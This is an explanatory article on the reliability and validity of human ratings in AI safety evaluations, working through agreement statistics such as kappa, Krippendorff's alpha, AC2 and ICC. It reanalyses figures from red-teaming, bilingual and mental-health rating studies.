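# Human Ratings in AI Safety Evaluation: Reliability, Validity and Order Effects

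## What is a human safety rating, and what must be true for it to count as a measurement?

A human safety rating is a person's recorded judgement of how harmful, honest or helpful an AI's output is. The output usually comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies and academic groups collect thousands of these judgements and reduce them to a figure for each model, such as an average harm score or the percentage of answers that raters found unsafe. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and judgements, have spent about a century working out when such figures can be trusted.

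### From a prompt to a published figure

A rating starts with a prompt, the text that a user (or a tester posing as one) sends to the model. The prompt and the model's response together form the item. A rater reads the item and scores it using an instruction or a rubric, a guide that explains what each score means. Evaluators then combine the scores and report the result as a fact about the model.

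Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, did this on a large scale. Twenty-six red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out illegal, deceptive or unethical content. The researchers sent every prompt to four models and later to each model's successor, collecting 2,904 responses in each round. Annotators who did not know which model had written a response scored it from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). In the second round, twelve annotators produced 34,848 scores, exactly twelve per response. The published figures include an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got harmful content out of the model, which was 0.55 for Mistral's Pixtral Large and 0.19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

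That 0.19 leaves out a good deal of information. The scale gives a 1 to both a flat refusal and a full, useful and harmless answer. The Claude models refused more often than the others, and Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to these refusals, not to safer writing.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 50 prompts, and three raters score every answer for harm from 1 to 5. This produces 300 scores, 150 per model. If A averages 1.8 and B averages 2.2, the difference alone does not establish that A is safer.

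### Formats and raters

Some raters only assign a label, such as harmful or not harmful, instead of a score on a five-point scale, and the developer reports a percentage. In practice there are often more than two labels. The 18 bilingual annotators for *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, could choose between safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Labels are quick to assign, but they don't record severity, so a mildly insulting answer and a working recipe for poison each count as one unsafe response.

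Likert-type ratings, scores on a short ordered scale, keep some of that information. They were already the usual choice for judging machine-written text before chatbots became popular. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count that found them in 82 of 147 studies. The numbers mean little without their anchors, the descriptions attached to each point. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four experienced annotators scored responses for safety, and a 4 meant "mostly safe". On the scale that Ford and colleagues used, a 4 meant "very harmful". The annotation guide for the weak-supervision study also gives its scale as 1 to 5 in one place and prints anchors from 0 to 5 in another, an inconsistency that can lead two raters to use different scales.

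The remaining common format shows a rater two responses and asks which is better. People seem to find this easier. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes an experiment by Belz and Kow in which preference judgements detected differences between systems better than a rating scale did, and varied less from person to person. But a preference doesn't show whether either response is safe, because raters can choose the less dangerous of two dangerous answers. They may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had more than 736 clinicians pick the better of two medical answers and also score answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2. The model that clinicians preferred most strongly had a failing harmlessness score (−1 or lower) in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model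 near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, so these percentages do not rank them by safety, but they are a reason not to read a preference score as a safety score.

Who does the rating also matters. Crowd workers, recruited through online platforms, are cheap and plentiful, but most have no special knowledge of the subject. Trained staff learn a rubric and apply it for weeks or months. Domain experts cost the most, and evaluators use them when a layperson could not spot the harm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience. After training and calibration, three of the six independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on a structured form, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The official verdict was the one that at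 least two of the three gave.

### True score plus error

The oldest model in psychometrics, classical test theory, splits any score into two parts:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Suppose A's answer to prompt 7 has a true harm score of 2, and the three raters give it 2, 3 and 1. Their errors are 0, +1 and −1, so the average equals the true score. The model assumes that errors average out to zero over many repetitions and are uncorrelated with the true score. Anyone who reports a plain average has in effect adopted this model, and Jo and Wilson (2025) complain in *Position* that most AI evaluations do so without saying so.

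If the assumptions hold, the variance of the observed scores (their spread, in squared units) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. That gives an exact meaning to reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the true scores of the answers from A and B have a variance of 1.0 and the errors have a variance of 0.25. Reliability is then 1.0/1.25, or 0.80. Suppose the prompts are then replaced with 50 tamer ones, to which both models give nearly harmless answers, and the true variance falls to 0.1. With the same raters making errors of the same size, reliability drops to 0.1/0.35, or 0.29, because the answers now differ less from one another.

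Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, studied a language model used as a judge to check short answers against ten-point checklists. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved a standard reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. On real answers, the coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for an error-free answer key. The coefficient treats inconsistency between checklist points as error, so it could not isolate the judge's mistakes. To interpret a reliability figure, readers need to know which items went into it and what counted as error.

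If the random errors of the three raters are independent, the error variance of their mean is a third of that of a single score. Averaging over more prompts also reduces random error, but it does not reduce rater severity, a person's stable tendency to score high or low. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* sets out a fuller model in which a score consists of the item's own value, a constant bias for the rater and random noise. If the rater who gave prompt 7 a 3 adds a point to every score, averaging over another 500 prompts will not remove that point. Reducing this bias requires more raters or a design in which severity cancels out.

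Reliable scores may still lack construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after, in this case harm. If model B gives a calm, tidy and courteous answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller, all three raters, none of them a pharmacist, might give it a 1 and do so again next week. Their scores would be perfectly consistent but wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the milder example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A constant error like this doesn't affect comparisons, because it raises both readings equally, but it would invalidate a claim that a model's average harm stays below some limit. The painkiller error is worse because it also biases comparisons in favour of whichever model writes more politely.

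Validity still requires reliability. Under the classical model, the correlation between observed and true scores equals the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.80 gives a correlation of 0.89, while 0.29 gives only 0.53. Researchers estimate reliability with agreement coefficients and test construct validity separately, and a good result on one does not establish the other.

### Same raters or different raters

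An evaluator comparing A with B has to decide who sees what. In a within-subject design the same rater judges outputs from every model. In a between-subject design each rater judges outputs from one model only. (The "subject" is the rater, a holdover from experiments on people.) Suppose B's answer to prompt 7 is one point more harmful than A's:

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
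| Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Rater 2 (harsh) | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Rater 3 (lenient) | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The raters give each answer different scores, but they agree on the difference between A's score and B's. If rater 2 had seen only A and rater 3 only B, A would have scored 3 and B would have scored 2, making the safer answer look more harmful.

*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, had four raters score prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. These scores were for prompts rather than competing models, but when raters score models, it is also best to compare each rater's scores with that same rater's other scores.

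Having the same raters score both models greatly reduces the number of raters needed. Suppose the 50 prompts are fixed, severity varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the remaining noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the same three raters score everything, severity cancels, and the standard error of the difference between A and B (the typical size of its chance error) is √(2 × 0.64/150), or about 0.09 points. With three raters for A and three others for B, severity adds 2 × 0.25/3 to the variance, and the standard error rises to 0.42, which is larger than the 0.4-point gap in the headline. Reducing the contribution from severity alone to 0.09 would take about 59 raters per model.

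A rater's harshness cancels out only if it is the same for both models. If a rater marks A down for its chatty style, that penalty remains in the difference between the two models' scores. Within-subject designs need fewer raters, but each rater sees answers from both models, so a moderately unsafe answer from B may seem mild right after a very unsafe one from A. Psychologists call this a carry-over effect.

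### What the scores are for

The simplest use of human safety ratings is to compare models. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious distress. The company reported that its new GPT-5 model gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. It also reported that the experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

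Developers also use human judgements to train models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material, and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, so the model can learn behaviour that raters reward by mistake.

Human scores also increasingly serve as the standard for checking automated judges, which can score far more responses than any group of people. Bentley and colleagues compared an automated judge with the majority verdicts of their clinicians. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the automated judge scored 0.81 against their consensus. Some developers now publish the automated scores directly. The safety figures in Google DeepMind's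 August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), come from automated evaluations, while people review the content that those evaluations flag. Human ratings still play a part, but they are further removed from the published figures and harder for outsiders to inspect.

### Whose true score?

All of this arithmetic requires a true score, T. A person on a bathroom scale has a weight whether or not the scale works, but it is hard to say what T would be for harm. Classically, the true score is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement, so it depends on who repeats it. If the same rater repeats the judgement, T is that rater's average rating, and three raters may have three different true scores for one answer. If each repetition draws a new rater from some population, T is the average rating in that population, and it can change when the population does. *Expert Evaluation and the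 Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a safety dataset, DICES, in which raters' demographics predicted their disagreements.

Using experts as raters does not obviously help. The same mental health study attributes the disagreements among its experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. Sometimes the concept itself may be poorly defined. The Google data scientists give the example of a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar. If experts cannot agree on whether it shows a guitar, "guitar" may need a better definition. Harm could instead be defined by a response's actual consequences, which raters would then be estimating. That would give T a firm meaning and allow for a whole population of raters to be wrong, but the estimates could rarely be checked, because test responses seldom reach anyone they could hurt.

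When raters disagree, evaluators use a rule to reach a single result. The suicide-risk study used the majority verdict, which decided 113 of its 450 verdicts by two to one. *DisaBench* sent 143 disputed responses to a fifth rater, who called 57 of them harmful, and the overall harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6%. Suppose the three raters in the invented example give one of A's answers 1, 1 and 5. The mean is 2.3, the majority found the answer harmless, and a cautious developer might act on the 5 alone. Each rule implies a different T, and the equation fits all of them equally well.

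## How well do raters agree about harm, and why do the agreement statistics differ?

Researchers usually check the reliability of safety scores by having several people rate the same responses independently and calculating how closely they agree. They can choose from many agreement coefficients, and on the same ratings one can suggest near-perfect agreement and another almost none. Safety papers often report only one or two, so readers need to know what raises and lowers each one.

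### Agreement when harm is rare

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters gave the same label. With more than two raters, it is usually the share of matching pairs. Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Both choose "safe" for 90 and "unsafe" for 2. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater choosing "unsafe" for 4. Their overall agreement is high, at 92%, but they agreed on only 2 of the 10 responses that at least one of them labeled "unsafe".

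Two people who both say "safe" nearly all the time will often match by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their actual proportions. In the example, each rater chose "safe" 94% of the time, so Pe is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

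Now suppose that harm is common. Both raters say "safe" for 46 responses and "unsafe" for 46, and they again disagree on 8, with each rater calling four of those "unsafe". Agreement is still 92%, but Pe falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84. When harm is rare, kappa also depends on very few responses. In the first example, if both raters had called two of the eight disputed responses "unsafe" (one that each rater had called "safe"), kappa would have been 0.54 instead of 0.29.

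Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of newspaper and broadcast content, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same response and De is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when two ratings of the same response differ by more than two random ratings would. Alpha is popular in annotation projects because it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. The researcher chooses how to measure a disagreement. Nominal alpha counts any mismatch as 1, interval alpha squares the difference between the scores, and ordinal alpha uses the number of ratings that lie between them. In the rare-harm example, the 200 labels include 188 "safe" and 12 "unsafe",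 so two random labels differ 11.3% of the time. Nominal alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.113, or 0.29, the same as kappa.

The statistician Kilem Gwet considered this penalty for rare categories too harsh. Gwet's reasoning was that raters guess only when a case is hard to classify, and that a lopsided set of labels suggests few hard cases. The resulting coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term:

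Pe = Σ πc(1 − πc) / (K − 1)

Here πc is the share of all labels that fall in category c, and K is the number of categories. With two categories at 94% and 6%, Pe is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91. Kappa also uses 0.113, but as the chance that two random labels differ, whereas AC1 uses it as the chance that they match.

| 100 responses, two raters | Agreement | Kappa | Nominal alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
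| Harm rare (90 safe, 2 unsafe, 8 split evenly) | 92% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Harm common (46 safe, 46 unsafe, 8 split evenly) | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One rater calls everything safe, the other calls 8 unsafe | 92% | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

The last row shows why AC1 is not enough on its own. The first rater flagged nothing as unsafe and may not have read the responses, yet AC1 is 0.91, the same as for the earlier pair, who agreed on two unsafe responses. Kappa and alpha reveal the problem, but their value of 0.29 for the earlier pair can look like careless rating, even though those raters agreed on nearly every response. An evaluator looking for rare failures would learn more from the plain count, two responses flagged by both raters out of ten flagged by either, than from any of the coefficients.

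AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, two scores i and j on a K-point scale get a credit of 1 − (i − j)²/(K − 1)². On a five-point scale, scores of 1 and 2 get a credit of 0.94, and scores of 1 and 5 get none. The chance term also uses the weights. It is the sum of πc(1 − πc) multiplied by the total of all the weights and divided by K(K − 1).

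### Agreement when raters differ in severity

Agreement coefficients can also differ when harm is common. Suppose two raters score four responses for severity from 1 to 5. The first gives 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the second gives 2, 2, 3 and 3. They rank the responses in the same order, but the first rater scores each one two points higher.

Interval alpha for these scores is −0.4, so by this measure the raters agreed less than they would by chance. The two ratings of each response differ by 2, which makes the observed disagreement (Do) the square of that, or 4. The average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all eight is 2.86, and 1 − 4/2.86 is −0.4.

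The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a different idea. It splits the variance of the scores into a part that belongs to the items, a part that belongs to the raters (their severity) and a residual. It is really a family of coefficients, and the usual notation comes from a 1979 paper by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss. The versions that matter most for safety ratings are:

ICC(2,1) = Var(item) / (Var(item) + Var(rater) + Var(residual))

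ICC(2,k) = Var(item) / (Var(item) + (Var(rater) + Var(residual)) / k)

consistency ICC = Var(item) / (Var(item) + Var(residual))

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for one rater drawn from a larger pool, and ICC(2,k) does the same for the average of k raters. The consistency version drops severity from the denominator, so a rater who is always two points harsher does no damage. (It too has a form for averages, with the residual divided by k.)

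In the example, the item variance is 0.33, the rater variance is 2 and the residual is 0. ICC(2,1) is therefore 0.33/2.33, or about 0.14. Averaging the two raters' scores raises it to 0.25, and the consistency ICC is 1.0. All three figures come from the same two raters scoring the same four responses.

The right coefficient depends on the claim. The consistency ICC suits a within-subject comparison of two models, because each rater's severity cancels out. If a developer wants to claim that the average severity rating stays below 3, the result depends on which rater the developer hired, and only an absolute-agreement coefficient reflects this. Whether differences in rater severity are error or legitimate differences in standards, like those among the mental-health experts described earlier, is a separate question.

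The name of a coefficient does not fully specify how it was calculated. AC2 for these four responses is 0.16 on the full scale from 1 to 5. If software builds the scale only from the scores that occur in the data, it leaves out the unused 1, so a two-point gap becomes a larger fraction of the scale and AC2 drops to −0.60.

### Red-teaming studies: is low alpha a side effect of harmless outputs?

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, reported the first round of harm ratings, which the later two-round comparison extended. Seventeen trained annotators rated the first four models' responses on the same five-point scale, producing 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per response. Alpha was 0.799 overall but varied widely by model: 0.818 for GPT-4o, 0.794 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.689 for Pixtral 12B and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

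The overall figure is higher than three of the four model figures because the models differ so much in harmfulness. Mixing Pixtral's many harmful answers with Claude's few widens the spread of scores, which raises reliability. An alpha of 0.80 is therefore decent evidence that raters can tell a very harmful answer from a harmless one, but weaker evidence that they can tell two Claude answers apart.

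The usual explanation for a low alpha on a cautious model, as in the first worked example, is that nearly all the outputs are harmless, so they vary little in harmfulness. The follow-up by Ford and colleagues makes it possible to test this, because it gives agreement figures and score distributions for eight models. The last column of the table, newly calculated from those distributions, shows the AC2 to expect if raters ignored the response and drew their scores at random from the model's overall distribution (using a five-point scale and quadratic weights).

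| Model | Ratings of 1 (not at all harmful) | Default refusals | Alpha | AC2 | AC2 with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.77 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 0.912 | 0.866 | 0.52 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 31% | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.40 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 0.691 | 0.773 | −0.10 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 1% | 0.620 | 0.784 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 1% | 0.360 | 0.962 | 0.88 |
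| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 0.280 | 0.964 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.276 | 0.928 | 0.83 |

The share of harmless ratings does not by itself explain the differences in alpha. Raters gave a 1 (harmless) to 81% of answers from both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet alpha is 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had fewer harmless ratings than either and the lowest alpha of all.

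The spread of the scores explains only part of the difference in alpha. GPT-4o's harmful answers were often very harmful, with 5.2% of its ratings being 5s, compared with 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose remaining ratings were mostly 2s. The variance of the scores was about 1.24 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Claude, which should lower Claude's alpha. If raters had made errors of the same size on both models, halving the variance would have reduced alpha from 0.94 to roughly 0.88, an approximation that treats the scale as an interval one. Claude's alpha was well below that, so the raters did disagree more about its answers.

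One reason is probably that GPT-4o's responses were easier to rate. Annotators marked 63% of its ratings as default refusals, meaning generic replies such as "I can't help with that", which take little judgement to score. The three models with the most refusals also have the three highest alphas. The study's tally of default refusals contradicts its claim that the Claude models refused most often, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them only about 1% of the time. GPT-4o's refusal rate was also almost five times that of Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose low alpha Van Doren and Ford attributed to a high refusal rate.

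Refusals may also have affected the statistics in another way. In the follow-up, exact agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 64%. That can't be the share of matching pairs on the five-point scale, because 89% of the ratings were 1s and random pairs would match about 80% of the time. The figure makes sense if the researchers counted a default refusal as a sixth level, 0, as they did in their charts of disagreements. If they calculated alpha the same way, part of GPT-4o's 0.936 reflects agreement that the model refused rather than agreement about harm. Even so, the difference in spread would explain a fall in alpha only to about 0.80.

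The treatment of refusals might also explain why the two papers report different alphas for the same four models. The number of ratings is identical, but GPT-4o's alpha rose from 0.818 in the first paper to 0.936 in the second, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell from 0.534 to 0.280. A different distance function could also explain the changes. Alphas are hard to compare, even when they come from the same team, unless the papers report how they treated refusals and which distance function they used.

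Ford and colleagues found that most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, especially 1 and 2, and that pairs such as 1 and 5 were almost absent. They say this is why the Claude models and GPT-5 combine a low alpha with a high AC2, and their arithmetic is right. But a high AC2 is weak evidence of careful rating here, because the random-score column shows that raters who paid no attention to Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers could still have reached 0.88, close to the reported 0.962. Pixtral Large's AC2 of 0.784 is lower but much further above its random-score value of 0.13. Raters were much better at telling Pixtral's answers apart than Claude's, even though AC2 is higher for Claude.

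The boundary between ratings of 1 and 2 also affects the main results. The attack success rate counts any rating above 1 as a success, so a disagreement that barely lowers AC2 can change whether an attack counts as successful.

### The English and Spanish ratings

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in two languages. Translators put the prompts into Mexican Spanish, and four models answered them in both languages. Nine native speakers of US English rated the English answers and nine native speakers of Mexican Spanish rated the Spanish ones, on the same five-point scale. Each panel produced 26,136 ratings.

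The overall alpha was 0.533 and the overall AC2 was 0.874. (The paper's text gives AC2 as 0.974, but its table gives 0.874, which fits the other figures better.) The researchers attribute the low alpha to the large number of harmless answers rather than to real disagreement.

Their table suggests another cause. Alpha was 0.785 among the English raters and 0.670 among the Spanish raters, and the combined figure is lower than both. Percent agreement was 70.7% in English, 73.7% in Spanish and 65.7% overall. An average of two panels cannot be lower than both, so the overall calculation must have included pairs of one English rater and one Spanish rater, who had read different answers to the same prompt. When Pixtral Large gave a harmful answer in English and a harmless one in Spanish, the calculation counted the difference in ratings as disagreement. The separate figures for each language are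 therefore better measures of agreement.

Those figures again only partly support the harmless-outputs explanation. In Spanish, about 89% of the ratings for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were 1s, but alpha was 0.468 for Claude and 0.321 for GPT-5. In English, Pixtral Large's ratings were split almost evenly between harmless and harmful, the condition in which alpha should be highest, but its alpha was only 0.652. Qwen Omni, with 69% harmless ratings, reached 0.915.

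Which panel appears more consistent also depends on the coefficient. AC2 was slightly higher in Spanish (0.916, against 0.908 in English), and Ford and colleagues cite this in their bilingual study as evidence that the Spanish raters were no less consistent than the English ones. Alpha, however, was higher in English. Spanish answers received fewer harmful ratings overall, which by itself raises AC2 and lowers alpha, so neither comparison establishes which panel was more consistent.

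This study also provides an unplanned test of rater severity. It used nine of the twelve available English-speaking annotators, chosen to match the Spanish panel on age and gender. The follow-up across model releases had used twelve English-speaking annotators for the same four models and prompts, and the two papers appear to share these ratings. With nine raters instead of twelve, alpha rose from 0.360 to 0.574 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.276 to 0.398 for GPT-5, but barely changed for Qwen Omni (0.912 to 0.915).

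If the ratings are indeed the same, the three missing raters must have found some harm in about 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, because the share of its ratings above 1 was 19% with twelve raters and 11% with nine. They were also harsher than the rest on the other three models. Qwen Omni gave a mix of refusals and seriously harmful answers, and these differences were so large that a few severe raters had little effect on alpha. Claude's answers differed much less, so the same severity largely determined its alpha.

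Mostly harmless output contributes to a low alpha because the outputs differ little in actual harm, which makes disagreement between raters large by comparison. But it does not cause that disagreement. The raters in these studies appear to have had different ideas of where mild harm begins, and high AC2 values made that easy to overlook.

### Clinicians rating suicide risk

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark that Bentley and colleagues tested, has a very different design. Its clinicians filled in a 30-item form covering five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it directed the user to human help. For each aspect they chose one of four options. The best was "best practice" and the worst was "high potential for harm". Between them was an option for replies that fell short but were unlikely to hurt anyone, and the fourth was for aspects that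 did not apply to the conversation.

The published counts are enough to recalculate the clinicians' nominal alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Three clinicians judged each of 450 conversation-aspect combinations, which makes 1,350 pairs of ratings. Of those pairs, 229 disagreed, so Do is 0.1696. The four options took 34%, 31%, 24% and 12% of the ratings, so two random ratings would differ 72% of the time (De = 0.7225). Alpha is 1 − 0.1696/0.7225, or 0.765, which matches the published figure after rounding. No option was rare, so this alpha doesn't have the problem in the first worked example.

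Nominal alpha ignores the size of a disagreement, and the most common disagreement here was also the most serious. In 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The team also ran an ordinal version, which takes severity into account, and a version that allowed for the rule that some answers on the first aspect automatically fill in the rest. These estimates were between 0.76 and 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of nominal alpha.

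Combining the five aspects probably raised the overall alpha. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 54% of ratings of whether the chatbot confirmed the risk, but in less than 1% of ratings of whether it held a supportive conversation. Part of the agreement above chance therefore comes from differences between the aspects, which any trained rater would know about, rather than differences between conversations. Bentley and colleagues report that alpha varied across the separate aspects and had wider confidence intervals, because some options were rare within each aspect. Clinicians disagreed about 34% of the time when rating guidance to human care.

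Raters also agreed most often about GPT-4o, though with only 30 conversations per chatbot, the intervals overlapped. Practice ratings had already suggested that longer, more complicated replies were harder to score consistently. That is consistent with the red-teaming results, where GPT-4o gave short refusals and agreement was high.

### Is CASTLE's 0.87 for one rater or ten?

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether chatbots respond safely to students with different ages, personalities and emotional states. Ten expert annotators each rated 4,000 instances, half in Chinese and half in English, from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, emotional empathy and fit with the student. The reported ICCs were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.84 respectively, and 0.87 for the safety score, which is the average of the three ratings.

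The paper's main text calls these figures human–human ICCs and does not say which form they take. With ten raters this makes an enormous difference. If 0.87 describes the average of all ten, the figure for a single rater follows from a standard conversion:

ICC(single) = ICC(average) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC(average))

With k = 10, this gives 0.87/(10 − 9 × 0.87), or about 0.40. The empathy scale's 0.82 would become 0.31. If 0.87 already describes a single rater, the average of the ten would have a reliability of about 0.985, which would be extraordinary for judgements of empathy and emotional risk. The reported figures therefore seem more likely to describe the average of the ten raters, but this is a guess from the size of the numbers.

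Either form of the ICC could be the right one to report. Jia and colleagues used the mean of the ten annotators' ratings as their reference score, and the averaged ICC measures the reliability of that mean. But another team that hired only one expert might get a reliability of 0.40 rather than 0.87. The CASTLE figure also doesn't show that the education experts agreed more than the clinicians, whose alpha was 0.77, because alpha describes individual ratings, however many raters take part, and the CASTLE figure may describe an average. It is also unclear whether the ICC measures consistency or absolute agreement. If it measures consistency, ten annotators with very different levels of severity could still have produced it.

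A chance-corrected coefficient can be high even when one category is rare, provided raters recognise the rare cases reliably. In a separate part of the same project, ten annotators audited 4,000 of the artificial student profiles and questions, marking each as valid or invalid on four criteria. On average they marked 93.2% as valid, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.890. With so few invalid cases, that implies that two annotators disagreed only about 1.4% of the time and nearly always picked out the same invalid cases. The annotators were judging whether the test material was realistic, which may be much easier than judging harm.

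### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers usually interpret agreement by looking up the coefficient in a set of bands. The best-known bands come from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who illustrated their methods with neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They acknowledged in the same paper that the divisions were arbitrary.

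Klaus Krippendorff recommended stricter limits for alpha, with at least 0.800 for dependable data and 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions. For the ICC, many papers follow Terry Koo and Mae Li, who in 2016 proposed 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as the boundaries between poor, moderate, good and excellent reliability. The familiar minimum of 0.70 comes from educational and psychological testing, where people often trace it to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. Bentley and colleagues apply 0.70 to alpha. Their alpha of 0.77 and the lower end of its confidence interval both meet that minimum, but 0.77 is below Krippendorff's 0.800.

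These limits are conventions for particular coefficients, and none comes from a study of how much disagreement a safety decision can tolerate. In the rare-harm example, kappa is 0.29, which is fair on Landis and Koch's scale. AC1 for the same labels is 0.91, which would be almost perfect if a researcher applied the kappa bands to it. The four severity scores in the second example have a consistency ICC in the excellent range and an ICC(2,1) in the poor range. CASTLE's 0.87 is good on Koo and Li's scale if it is the reliability of a single rater, but if it is the reliability of the average of ten raters, a single rater's reliability is poor.

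Borrowed bands such as "almost perfect" are especially misleading for AC2 when a model is mostly harmless. By the calculation above, raters who scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at random, but with the same distribution of scores, would get 0.88, which falls in that band. It is more useful to compare an AC2 value with the one such random scores would give, which researchers can calculate from a table of how often raters used each score.

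The reliability required also depends on the decision. Nunnally thought 0.70 was enough for the early stages of research but wanted at least 0.90 when a score would decide something important about an individual. Similarly, in safety evaluation, a modest single-rater reliability may be enough to compare two models over thousands of responses, because averaging reduces random error, but it is too low to decide from one person's rating whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user was safe.

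## Is disagreement between raters error, or a difference in standards?

Agreement coefficients measure how much raters disagree but not why. Raters may have made mistakes, the response may be open to more than one reading, or the raters may hold different views about what a chatbot ought to do. Averaging their scores works well for mistakes but is questionable when raters hold different standards, because the average may describe a standard that nobody holds. Mental health has become an important test case because the raters are often experienced clinicians and still disagree.

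### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from vague to explicit, and the researchers designed them around particular dangers, such as a model supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion.

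The three psychiatrists gave each response eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Two scores covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six covered quality, including empathy and "boundaries" (how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI and pointed to professional help). Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on separate examples and discussing where their scores differed. They then worked alone and produced 8,640 scores.

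| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
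| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

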